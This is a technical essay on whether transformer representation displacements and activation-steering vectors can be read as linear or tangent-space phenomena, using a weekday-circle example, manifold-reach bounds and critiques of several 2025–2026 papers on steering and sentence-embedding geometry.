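# Linear approximations to representation displacements in transformers, and the limits of the tangent-space reading in activation steering

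## What is a representation displacement, and what would make it linear?

A representation displacement is the change in a neural network's internal state that results from a change in its input. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, this state consists of long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" in a prompt, for example, moves the point. Activation steering methods move it directly by adding a vector to the internal state while the model runs, in the hope that the output will change as it would have under a different input. Steering needs no retraining, and one vector can work for thousands of inputs if the displacements it approximates are simple enough. Researchers usually call such displacements linear, but they use the word for several properties that do not imply one another.

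### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, h, which the literature also calls an activation or a representation. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it:

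h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probability that each token comes next.

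A linear probe detects what a hidden state encodes. Researchers collect hidden states h from inputs whose property they already know (the text is French, the statement is true) and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the property. If the prediction also succeeds on fresh inputs, the property is linearly decodable at that layer. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when they classified stones as "black" or "white", but 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours".

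A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the hidden state. The early recipe in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracts one hidden state from the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) extended this to an average over many examples. For N pairs of prompts, x⁺ with the wanted property and x⁻ without it, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the formula as

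v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

and the intervention replaces h by h + αv, where the number α is the steering strength. The average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages, hence the common name "difference of means". Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with a vector for code safety: the average hidden state over safe prompts minus the average over malicious ones. A steering vector of this kind is therefore an average displacement, and it can do the work of the individual displacements only as far as they resemble their average.

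Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, where d is the dimension of the hidden space, and people often compare them or swap one for the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are different kinds of object. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of the hidden space by ten. A displacement along that coordinate, such as a steering vector, also becomes ten times longer, but the probe's weight on that coordinate must become ten times smaller to keep the probe's output the same. Treating one as the other therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in hidden space.

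The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that language models encode concepts as directions in hidden space. It goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a feature found not to be a direction was not one of the "some". The survey therefore recommends specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset every time.

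In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that people use the hypothesis to mean at least three things: that differences between matched pairs that vary in a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. A slightly different division is more useful for displacements and steering.

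### Four claims under one name

Let T be a transformation of the input and h(x) the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The displacement of x under T is

D(x) = h(Tx) − h(x)

and h(x) is its base point. In the experiments of Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, for example, x is a short story with the question "What topic is this text about?", and T replaces the question by "What emotion does this text express?". Someone who calls the effect of T linear may mean any of the following.

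1. Constant displacement: D(x) = v for every x. The transformation is a translation, a shift of all hidden states by the same vector.
2. Subspace: every D(x) is a combination of the same k directions, with k much smaller than d.
3. Affine map: one matrix M and one vector b give h(Tx) = M h(x) + b for all x. Written as a displacement, this is D(h) = (M − I)h + b, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Proportional response: if F is the function that computes the output from h, then F(h + αv) − F(h) = αg, where g does not depend on α. Doubling the steering strength doubles the change in the output.

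A constant displacement is the strictest condition on D. It implies the subspace claim with k = 1 and the affine claim with M = I and b = v, but neither claim implies a constant displacement. For example, setting the hidden state's component along some unit vector u to a target value t produces the displacement (t − u·h)u. This displacement is affine and always lies along one line, but its length depends on how far the component initially was from t. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this as a practical objection to adding a fixed vector, which takes no account of how much of the target behaviour is already present in a given context. Park and colleagues' definition allows for differing lengths because it only requires the differences between matched pairs to point the same way.

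The subspace and affine claims are also independent of each other. If D(h) = (u·h)²v, every displacement lies along v, but no affine map produces these displacements, because doubling u·h makes the displacement four times as long. Conversely, a transformation that lengthens every hidden state by 10% is affine, but its displacements, 0.1h, span as many dimensions as the hidden states themselves. The affine claim also requires that h(x) determine h(Tx). This can fail when two inputs have nearly the same hidden state at one token but differ in the surrounding tokens, because attention can then produce different hidden states after T is applied.

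Proportional response depends on the rest of the model, and on T only through the choice of v. Even if the displacements were identical for every input, the output could still jump, saturate or reverse as α grew.

The subspace claim is the easiest of these to satisfy, because any N vectors lie in a subspace of at most N dimensions. A hundred displacements in a 4,096-dimensional space span at most a hundred dimensions, as would a hundred random vectors. The claim is informative only when it fixes k well below the number of displacements, states how much error to tolerate, and preferably is tested on displacements that were not used to find the subspace. Affine maps have the same problem, because with no more than d + 1 hidden states in general position, some affine map reproduces any displacements exactly. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore fit their maps, which range from translations through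 affine maps to a small neural network, on one part of their stimuli and score them on the rest. A claim of proportional response needs to specify the range of α, since nearly every smooth function looks proportional over a short enough step.

The famous word analogies assume a constant displacement, so the vector from "man" to "woman" should equal the vector from "king" to "queen". How well this holds depends heavily on the test set. Lee and colleagues cite 75% accuracy for GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, on a standard analogy test, but under 30% on a larger test with other relations.

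### Seven weekdays on a circle

A small example keeps the four claims apart. Put the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle in hidden space, with centre c and radius r, in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors u and w. Number the days k = 0 (Monday) to k = 6 (Sunday), so that day k sits at the angle θₖ = 2πk/7 and neighbours are 51.4° apart:

hₖ = c + r(cos θₖ u + sin θₖ w)

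Let T be "one day later", with Monday following Sunday. Subtracting neighbouring points gives

Dₖ = 2r sin(π/7) [−sin(θₖ + π/7) u + cos(θₖ + π/7) w]

All seven displacements have the same length, about 0.87r, but each is rotated 51.4° from the one before, so they point in seven different directions. They span the plane of u and w, so the subspace claim holds exactly with k = 2.

The seven displacements sum to zero, because seven steps of one day lead back to the start. The difference-of-means recipe, with each day as x⁻ and the next day as x⁺, therefore returns the zero vector. The mean is the single vector with the smallest total squared error, so by that measure no fixed vector fits the seven displacements better than the zero vector. Taking a vector from one pair of days does not help either. The Monday-to-Tuesday vector is right for Monday, but adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.76r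 from the centre, well off the circle, and moves the angle backward, to between Wednesday and Thursday.

The displacements around any closed sequence of seven states add up to zero, whether or not the states lie on a circle, so they span at most six dimensions. Only the drop from six dimensions to two is information about the layout.

The affine claim holds exactly on the same seven points where constant displacement fails completely. Let R be the rotation by 51.4° in the plane of u and w that leaves all other directions unchanged. Then D(h) = (R − I)(h − c) for all seven days, which has the required form with M = R and b = (I − R)c.

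If T is instead "make it Friday", all seven displacements end at Friday, and their average is the vector from the centre of the circle to Friday. This is a usable steering vector in the sense that adding it to each of the other six days brings that day's direction from the centre closer to Friday's, although none lands exactly on Friday. Much practical steering also has a target and no cycle, which may be one reason difference-of-means vectors work as often as they do.

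Real models come fairly close to the drawing. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) report that neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B are 44° to 60° apart, and argue that the model has seven separate states there rather than a continuous ring.

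In a footnote, Engels and colleagues describe such a circle as both linear, because it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear, because that subspace has more than one dimension. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, responding to their work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that his group's earlier definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He regards the second idea as the deeper one. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling. A circle can meet both conditions if each day is a ray from a common zero point and a change of day is a rotation from one ray to another. However, adding a fixed vector cannot produce that rotation from every starting day, so a representation can be linear in Olah's sense even if a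 constant steering vector fails on it. The plane of displacements is a tangent space, the set of directions in which one can move along a curve from a given point, only under further conditions.

### Two places where nonlinearity can enter

The bend in the weekday circle arises between the input and the hidden state, and a second kind of nonlinearity arises between the hidden state and the output. Lee and colleagues call these stages representation formation and representation use, and stress that claims about one are logically distinct from claims about the other. Probes test formation, so a probe can decode a property that the later layers never use.

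The additive form of the residual stream might suggest that use, at least, is linear. A description on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a web publication on interpretability, has each layer reading from the stream by a linear projection and writing to it by addition. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why proportional response does not follow. Add v to the hidden state at layer q. At a later layer ℓ, the new hidden state is

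h′ = h + v + (changes in the outputs of layers q + 1 to ℓ)

The vector v travels forward unchanged, but the last term changes because every later layer receives a different input and computes a different output from it. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. Normalisation divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, so a large added vector shrinks everything else in relative terms. Attention mixes in information from other tokens. Additive edits often work anyway, although the architecture doesn't guarantee it. The note describes this as an interesting empirical finding, perhaps a by-product of what residual connections make easy to learn.

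After the last layer the situation is better. Park and colleagues write the probability of the next token y after a context x as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final vector and γ(y) the stored vector for the token y. Adding αv to λ(x) changes the logit of y by α v·γ(y), in exact proportion to α. The probabilities do not follow suit, because the tokens compete for a total of one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model whose output stage is entirely linear, that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases. "The output responds linearly" can thus be true of the logits and false of the probabilities in the same experiment. Park and colleagues' theorems on probes and steering belong to this final stage too, and Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify claims about the intermediate layers, which is where experiments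 tend to find steering most effective.

Either nonlinearity can occur without the other. If the logit for each day on the weekday circle is the dot product of h − c with the vector from the centre c to that day, then every logit is a linear function of the hidden state h (plus a constant) and the correct day always scores highest, even though the layout is still curved. Conversely, hidden states for temperature might lie along a straight line and feed a neuron whose output is zero below some threshold and increases above it.

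A steering vector can fail because it points the wrong way from a given base point, and then no positive strength α will correct it. It can also fail because it drives the later layers too far despite pointing the right way, and then a smaller α may be enough. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments include a control that helps to distinguish these cases. They run the model on one prompt, replace the hidden state at a single layer with the one their fitted map predicts for another prompt, and continue the computation. In a separate run, they insert the hidden state that the other prompt actually produces. If the actual state produces the new behaviour and the predicted one does not, the map has missed information that the later layers use. If the actual state also fails, a better map at that layer and token will not be enough, because the hidden states at the surrounding tokens still come from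 the old prompt.

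## When can a subspace of displacements be called a tangent space?

On the weekday circle, the seven one-day displacements span a plane, but the tangent space at each day is only a line. At Monday, the forward and backward directions along the circle both lie on that line. The plane's other dimension points towards the centre, and no small movement along the circle goes that way. A short steering step in a tangent direction stays close to the curve, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step, but a step in another direction in the plane can leave the curve at once.

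### From chords to tangents

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat up close, as a curve looks like a straight line and a surface like a plane. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which you can move along it, and can be far smaller than the dimension of the space around it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval et al., 2026) gives one or two as the typical dimension for concepts in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and one for the days of the week. The tangent space at a point p is the set of directions in which you can move along the manifold from p. It has the same dimension as the manifold, and its orientation usually changes as p moves.

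If the hidden states before and after a transformation both lie on a manifold, the displacement is the chord between them. Suppose that the strength t of the transformation can vary continuously, and let c(t) be the hidden state at strength t. A Taylor expansion gives

c(t) = c(0) + t c′(0) + t² c″(0)/2 + …

The vector c′(0) is tangent to the curve at the base point c(0). Dividing the displacement c(t) − c(0) by t gives c′(0) + t c″(0)/2 + …, so the direction of the displacement approaches the tangent as t goes to zero. At larger t, the second-derivative term turns the displacement away from the tangent.

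A manifold's reach, τ, limits how far its tangent space can turn. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) define τ in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* as the largest number such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius r has reach r, because its centre is equally far from all of its points. Every convex set has infinite reach, as *The Chordal Distance Transform of Geometric Loops and its Persistent Homology* (2026) notes, so a flat subspace does too. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or has a bottleneck, where distant parts of it nearly touch. A hairpin curve may be almost straight for most of its length, but if its arms are 0.2 apart, its reach is at most 0.1, and a displacement from one arm to the other can be perpendicular to the tangent.

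Let p and q be two points of the manifold at distance d from each other, and let δ be the distance from q to the tangent space at p. Then

δ ≤ d²/(2τ)

The sphere that touches the tangent space at p and passes through q has a radius ρ that satisfies d² = 2ρδ, by Pythagoras' theorem. Aamari and colleagues explain that the reach is a lower bound on this radius for every pair of points, which gives the inequality. *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise* (2023) derives the converse, that a manifold has a reach of at least τ if every pair of its points satisfies the inequality.

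Dividing δ by d gives the sine of the angle between the chord and the tangent space, so that sine is at most d/(2τ). The bound gives no information once d reaches 2τ, because a sine never exceeds 1. *A remark on the reach and upper bounds on some extrinsic geometry* (2025) notes that every smooth compact manifold has a positive reach, so a positive reach alone does not justify the tangent-space approximation. The displacements must also be short relative to the reach.

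For the weekday circle with radius 1, the reach is 1, and the one-day chord is 0.868, or 87% of the reach. The chord makes an angle of 25.7° with the tangent at its starting day, and the next day lies 0.377 from the tangent line, which is exactly d²/2, the maximum the bound allows. In the Taylor expansion, the quadratic term is 45% as long as the linear one. Steering from Monday along the tangent by the length of the arc to Tuesday (0.898) ends 1.34 from the centre, 34% too far out, and misses Tuesday by 0.39.

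| Step on a circle of radius 1 | Chord | Angle to tangent | Distance from tangent line | Overshoot of a tangent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° (36 points) | 0.174 | 5° | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 30° (one month) | 0.518 | 15° | 0.134 | 13% |
| 51.4° (one day) | 0.868 | 25.7° | 0.377 | 34% |
| 102.9° (two days) | 1.564 | 51.4° | 1.223 | 105% |
| 154.3° (three days) | 1.950 | 77.1° | 1.901 | 187% |

The angles and percentages don't depend on the radius, because a larger circle has longer chords and a larger reach in the same proportion. Only more closely spaced points would bring the chords closer to the tangent direction. A displacement of three days runs almost straight across the circle, at a large angle to the tangent.

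### Concepts with nothing in between

The Taylor expansion requires a continuous parameter t, which many transformations in steering research lack. No prompt lies a tenth of the way from "Monday" to "Tuesday", or from a question about a story's topic to one about its emotion. Text consists of discrete tokens, so prompts produce a countable set of separate hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, in a realistically initialised model, adding a random steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces. It extends the result to trained models and to difference-of-means vectors. The paper calls the space between reachable states "holes".

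A set of separate points has no tangent directions. But requiring an exact match is strict, since a steered state could miss a reachable one by a billionth and still count as unreachable. Researchers who speak of activation manifolds usually mean a smooth approximation to the points. Oozeer and colleagues make this explicit. Their data, which they call "finite and clustered", consist of a few hundred facts per task with about 21 paraphrases each. They claim that one can learn a useful low-dimensional approximation and compute steering paths on it, but not that a true smooth manifold exists.

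This position seems defensible, but it weakens what one can infer about tangents. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through the seven weekday states, and for any direction at Monday, at least one of them is tangent to it. A circle is a natural choice when the points are equally spaced, but the analyst still chooses it, and that choice determines the tangent at Monday.

Language models have some continuous families of hidden states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies the hidden states behind a model's prediction of a normal distribution, whose mean can take any value. As the mean changes, the states trace a curve that one can sample as finely as one likes. A tangent space also requires the hidden state to vary smoothly with the parameter. For instance, if slightly increasing a number changes how it splits into tokens, the state could jump and would then have no derivative at that point.

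### Pooled and local estimates

A common way to find a subspace of displacements is to collect them from many inputs and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the seven one-day displacements on the circle, PCA returns two components, each with exactly half of the variance. Together they span the plane that contains the whole circle, but neither is the tangent. The choice of axes is arbitrary because the variance is the same in every direction of the plane.

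Likewise, a curve that winds through ten dimensions has a one-dimensional tangent space at every point, but displacements pooled along its whole length span all ten dimensions. When the inputs are different sentences or stories, the base points may not lie on the same curve, and pooling then also mixes the directions of many curves. A pooled subspace coincides with the tangent space only if the tangent space is the same at every base point. One dominant component would be good evidence that it is, because it means that the displacements are parallel everywhere, which is more than a tangent reading requires. Five components could come from a flat five-dimensional manifold or from a single curve that bends, and we can't tell which without a separate estimate of the manifold's dimension.

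To estimate a tangent space properly, one has to work locally. Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2021), in *Tangent Space and Dimension Estimation with the Wasserstein Distance*, analyse local PCA, which uses only the neighbours of one point within some radius. In the version that *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) defines, one takes the displacements from a point Xᵢ to its neighbours Xⱼ within radius h and forms the matrix

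Σᵢ = 1/(n − 1) × the sum of (Xⱼ − Xᵢ)(Xⱼ − Xᵢ)ᵀ over those neighbours

where n is the total number of points. Its leading eigenvectors, as many as the manifold has dimensions, span the estimated tangent space. With enough points, the error in the angle is at most a constant times h/τ, and the constant grows when the points are unevenly spread. A lower bound on the reach is essential here. *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (2017) shows that smoothness at close range is not enough without it.

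The radius has to be small enough for curvature not to matter, but noise limits how small it can be. Roughly, curvature can tilt a single displacement of length d by an angle of d/(2τ), and noise of size σ tilts it by about σ/d. The sum is smallest at d = √(2στ), where it equals √(2σ/τ). If σ is 5% of the reach τ, this is about 18°. Averaging over many neighbours helps, but *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) finds a similar limit for local PCA, which it calls a geometric uncertainty principle.

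For weekdays, the result of local PCA depends heavily on which neighbours are included. If the radius around Monday includes only Tuesday and Sunday, the first component is exactly the tangent, because the two neighbours lie symmetrically on either side, and it accounts for 81% of the squared displacement. If the radius includes all six other days, 75% of the squared displacement lies along the direction towards the centre, so the first component is perpendicular to the tangent, even though every displacement still starts from Monday. The two-neighbour result also depends on equal spacing. If the neighbours are 44° and 60° away, the extremes that Gupta and colleagues report for neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B, the first component is 14° from the tangent.

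More prompts about weekdays would not solve the problem, because they would add hidden states around each of the seven days and none between them. The hidden states within a small radius of Monday would all come from Monday prompts, so local PCA would recover how those prompts differ, for example in their wording.

Image generators can avoid this problem because they start from continuous noise, which can be varied by small amounts. *GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing images from diffusion models, applies many small perturbations to an image's starting noise. The model turns each perturbed version into an image, and PCA of the differences from the original image gives the tangent directions there. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error grows with the curvature of the manifold, the size of the perturbations, and the image's distance from the manifold. Their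 method takes a short tangent step, projects the result back towards the manifold and periodically estimates the tangent again. A prompt can't be varied by similarly small amounts unless one perturbs the token vectors directly, and then the input no longer corresponds to any text.

### One generator, many tangent vectors

A transformation can follow one simple rule even though its tangent vector differs at every base point. Lie groups are the standard way to describe such transformations. A Lie group is a smoothly varying family of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations by every possible angle. The group is itself a manifold, and its tangent space at the identity (the transformation that changes nothing) is its Lie algebra. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (Kim, Kaba and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to undo unknown distortions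 of images and other data.

When the group acts on hidden states through matrices, an element of the Lie algebra is also a matrix, A, known as a generator. The exponential map converts it into a finite transformation:

exp(tA)h = h + tAh + t²A²h/2 + …

To first order in t, the displacement is tAh. The generator A is the same at every point, but the tangent vector Ah depends on h. On the weekday circle, with the centre as the origin, A sends u to w and w to −u, and exp(2πA/7) rotates the circle by one day. The tangent vector Ah is therefore different for each of the seven days.

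The distinction between A and Ah limits what PCA can show, because PCA returns vectors in hidden space, while a generator is generally a matrix that assigns a vector to every hidden state. The generator reduces to a single vector only for translations. For anything else, one has to fit a matrix to pairs of base points and displacements, as the affine fits to decoder hidden states do. Even a matrix may be too simple for the nonlinear actions that Kim and colleagues allow, because the Jacobian of such a transformation varies from point to point.

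A change in text also may not belong to a Lie group at all. Negating a sentence twice roughly restores its original meaning, but adding the same vector v twice to h gives h + 2v. Rotating by 180° twice would return to the start, but the displacement from one such rotation is a diameter of the circle, perpendicular to the tangent at the starting point. Paraphrasing has no obvious amount and no unique inverse.

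### Tangents in image recognition

The conditions for a tangent reading are much easier to meet in image recognition, where Patrice Simard, Yann LeCun and others at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed tangent methods in the early 1990s. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker) addresses the problem of comparing images without being misled by small shifts and rotations. Rotating an image of the digit "3" through a range of angles traces a curve in pixel space, which has one dimension per pixel. Adding shifts and changes of scale turns the curve into a higher-dimensional manifold.

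Ideally one would measure the distance between the manifolds of two images. Simard and colleagues point out that these manifolds generally have no formula and that finding the distance is a hard optimisation problem with multiple local minima. Their example shows how nonlinear a plain shift can be: as a "3" moves upwards, the pixel at its top middle oscillates from black to white three times. Tangent distance therefore replaces each manifold by its tangent plane at the image. For images P and Q, with their tangent vectors as the columns of matrices L_P and L_Q, it is the smallest value of

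|P + L_P a − Q − L_Q b|

over all coefficient vectors a and b. Ordinary linear algebra solves this.

A related method, tangent propagation, uses tangent vectors during training. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) train a network so that its outputs have a chosen derivative along each tangent vector. For example, if small rotations should not change a digit's class, the derivative in the direction of rotation should be zero. Simard and colleagues find this direction by rotating the pattern by a small angle and comparing the result with the original.

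Here the researchers choose a transformation with a continuous parameter and make the step as small as they like. They compute a separate tangent plane for each image, with one tangent vector per transformation, so they don't have to pool data across images and they know the dimension in advance. Using the same terms for language requires a separate argument for each of these points.

### A single operator for paraphrase

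Two recent works apply the tangent-space reading to sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is one vector for a whole sentence, usually from an encoder trained to place similar sentences close together. Unlike a decoder's hidden state, it is not processed by later layers, so the results describe how representations are arranged, not how a model responds to steering.

Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026), in *LAG-XAI*, describe paraphrasing as a flow along a "semantic manifold". They suppose that a smooth map Φ takes the embedding x of a sentence to the embedding x′ of its paraphrase. Near x, the differential dΦₓ approximates Φ linearly and maps the tangent space at x to the tangent space at x′. Since the differential can change with x, they assume that it is nearly the same throughout the space and replace all the differentials by one "global consensus operator":

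x′ ≈ Ax + t

Here t is a fixed vector and A is the average of the differentials. They estimate both from 13,063 training pairs of tweets, using 768-dimensional embeddings scaled to length 1. They also apply PCA to the pooled differences x′ − x and interpret the leading directions as approximate Lie algebra generators.

A differential describes how x′ changes when x changes slightly, so it justifies a linear map for sentences near one another. Tweets on many topics are not near one another, so using one linear map for all of them requires assuming that they share a differential. Treating the pooled differences as tangent directions also requires them to be short, and they are not. The average angle between paraphrases is 44.16°, which corresponds to a chord of 0.75 on a sphere of radius 1. The tangent directions at x of any manifold on this sphere are perpendicular to x, so a chord of that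 length from x ends at least 0.28 from the tangent space and makes an angle of at least 22° with it.

The experiments do not support the assumption. Mazurets and colleagues score each pair by the cosine similarity between x′ and the prediction Ax + t, and use the AUC to measure how well this score separates true paraphrases from other pairs. The AUC is the probability that a random true paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase, so guessing gives 0.5. The fitted affine map reaches 0.7713, while the plain cosine similarity between x and x′ reaches 0.8405. They conclude that the affine map captures about 80% of the encoder's above-chance performance and describe the loss as a trade-off for interpretability. But leaving x unchanged is also an affine map, with A = I and t = 0, so the fitted map does worse than another affine map that requires no fitting.

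Individual predictions support the same conclusion. In one example from a second Twitter corpus, a headline and its near-copy are 13.62° apart, a distance of 0.24. The operator's prediction is 1.10 from the near-copy, over four times as far as the unchanged embedding. In the two other examples from that corpus, the operator's errors are 0.96 and 1.27, compared with 0.72 and 0.77 for the unchanged embedding.

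*LAG-XAI* also reports that paraphrasing barely stretches or compresses the space, which Mazurets and colleagues call local isometry. They measure this by how far the singular values of A, its stretching factors, deviate from 1 on average. But they fit A with a penalty that pulls it towards an orthogonal matrix, which does not stretch at all. The deviation falls from 0.01005 to 0.00025 as they raise the penalty's weight from 100 to 5,000, and a large enough weight would produce the same result with any data. Even a weight of 100 is large here, because the data, at most 13,063 vectors of length 1 spread over 768 dimensions, contribute no more than 17 per dimension on average to the same equation.

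The reported determinant of A (−0.836) also contradicts its reported rotation angle (27.84°). Because the determinant is negative, the orthogonal part of A includes a reflection. An orthogonal n × n matrix with a reflection has a trace of at most n − 2, so the paper's formula for the rotation angle gives at least 90°.

Fitting separate operators to different regions could test whether the differentials agree. Mazurets and colleagues fit operators for 15 topics, with an AUC of 0.98 on familiar topics and 0.59 on new ones. They attribute the drop to overfitting, which is plausible because each matrix has 589,824 entries and there are fewer than 900 pairs per topic on average. But if the local operators are this unreliable, we cannot use them to show that the true differentials agree. They also acknowledge that their model is a first-order approximation best suited to moderate paraphrases, and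 that it uses PCA in place of true logarithm and exponential maps.

### Tangent vectors on the embedding sphere

These maps are at the centre of Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), a method that Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, apply to negation, conditionality and politeness. Their embeddings lie on a unit sphere. For a neutral sentence n and its changed version v, at an angle θ from each other, the logarithm map gives

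logₙ(v) = θ (v − cos θ n)/|v − cos θ n|

This is a vector in the sphere's tangent space at n that points towards v and has length θ. The exponential map reverses the operation by moving a distance θ along the sphere from n in that direction. On the weekday circle, the corresponding step of 0.898 from Monday lands exactly on Tuesday instead of 34% too far from the center. RISE therefore doesn't need short displacements, because the maps are exact at every distance except between opposite points of the sphere.

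The tangent vectors are still based at different points of the sphere, so they lie in different spaces. RISE rotates each n to a common reference point, applies the same rotation to its tangent vector, and averages the results into a prototype. To predict the negation of a new sentence, it rotates the prototype back to that sentence's embedding and applies the exponential map. Many rotations take n to the reference point, and they act differently on the remaining directions, so whether two sentences undergo "the same" change depends in part on how the rotation is chosen.

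RISE uses tangent spaces of the sphere, not of a manifold of negated or polite sentences. With 3,072-dimensional embeddings, the tangent space at n has 3,071 dimensions and excludes only the direction of n. Random vectors scaled to length 1 would have the same tangent spaces. The substantive claim is that the rotated tangent vectors agree well enough for their average to predict new cases.

RISE's predictions match their targets fairly well, with a mean cosine similarity across three embedding models and seven languages of 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. Freenor and Alvarez compare RISE with a mean difference vector and with Procrustes alignment, which fits one rotation to the whole space. They do not compare it with the unedited sentence, which may already be very similar to the target when only a word or two changes. Procrustes reaches 0.99 on an English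 grammar dataset, above RISE's 0.97, but only 0.25 to 0.62 when transferring between languages, where RISE reaches 0.74 to 0.89. A single rotation of the whole space therefore seems to transfer less well than an average tangent vector, which is another reason for caution about a global operator.

Freenor and Alvarez also report that RISE transformations commute, meaning their order hardly matters, and take this as strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. For small steps, their theorem bounds the difference between the results of the two orders by a constant times the product of the step lengths. But the proof uses only the geometry of the sphere and the smoothness of the rotations, so the theorem would hold equally for two random prototypes and isn't evidence of how a language model encodes meaning.

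The mean difference vector does about as well as RISE, with 0.97 against 0.97 on the grammar dataset, 0.83 against 0.84 on a dataset of sentence meaning, and 0.72 to 0.91 between languages. Freenor and Alvarez also compute this baseline with logarithm and exponential maps, so the near-tie suggests that rotating to a common reference point adds little. Testing whether following the sphere's curvature helps at all would require a comparison with plain vector addition.

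## How well do linear maps fit the displacements measured in real models?

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit plain vector addition and four richer maps to the same displacements inside a decoder, a comparison that is missing for RISE. They use three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B) and three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B). They use three datasets for each group, each with 1,000 to 1,920 stimuli. One of them, EmotionalStory, has 30 short stories for each of 64 combinations of emotion and topic.

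### Five maps between two prompts

Every stimulus goes through the model twice, once under prompt A and once under prompt B. Cheng and Kriegeskorte record the hidden state at the last input token in every layer, and then look for a single map that takes the A state of any stimulus to its B state. The five maps allow more and more freedom:

| Map | New hidden state | Effect on distances between stimuli | Rank by added variance |
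|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | h + b | None | 1 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + cQ(h − a) | Multiplies all of them by c | 3 |
| Rotation with axis scaling | b + SQ(h − a) | Stretches them along the coordinate axes | 4–5 |
| Affine map | b + M(h − a) | Stretches them along any directions | 2 |
| Small neural network | b + g(h − a) | Can also bend the layout | 4–5 |

Here a and b are vectors, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, S is a diagonal matrix, M is any matrix, and g is a network with one hidden layer. In five-fold cross-validation, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit each map on four fifths of the stimuli, score it on the remaining fifth, and rotate the roles until every stimulus has served as a test case. Let RSS₀ be the sum of the squared lengths of the displacements, and RSSₖ the sum of the squared errors that map k makes on held-out stimuli. Then

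R²ₖ = (RSS₀ − RSSₖ)/RSS₀

ΔR²ₖ = R²ₖ − R²ₖ₋₁

and ΔR²ₖ is the variance that map k adds to what the next simpler map explains. The five increments and the unexplained remainder sum to 1. An increment can be negative if the extra freedom makes predictions worse on new stimuli.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit the affine map with ridge regression, which penalises large entries in M. Without the penalty, the map could fit the training data perfectly, because even the largest dataset leaves only 1,536 training stimuli, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B.

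Translation explains the largest share of the displacement. It dominates the early layers and remains substantial throughout, while the other maps contribute mostly in the middle and late layers. The affine map adds the second-largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, then by axis scaling and the neural network, which add about the same amount. This order holds for all six kinds of prompt pair, which include switches between open questions, between yes/no questions, and from an irrelevant question ("What is the capital of France?") to a relevant one. The shares vary by model. In the early layers of OPT-2.7B, for example, translation explains less than in the other two language models, and rotation explains more.

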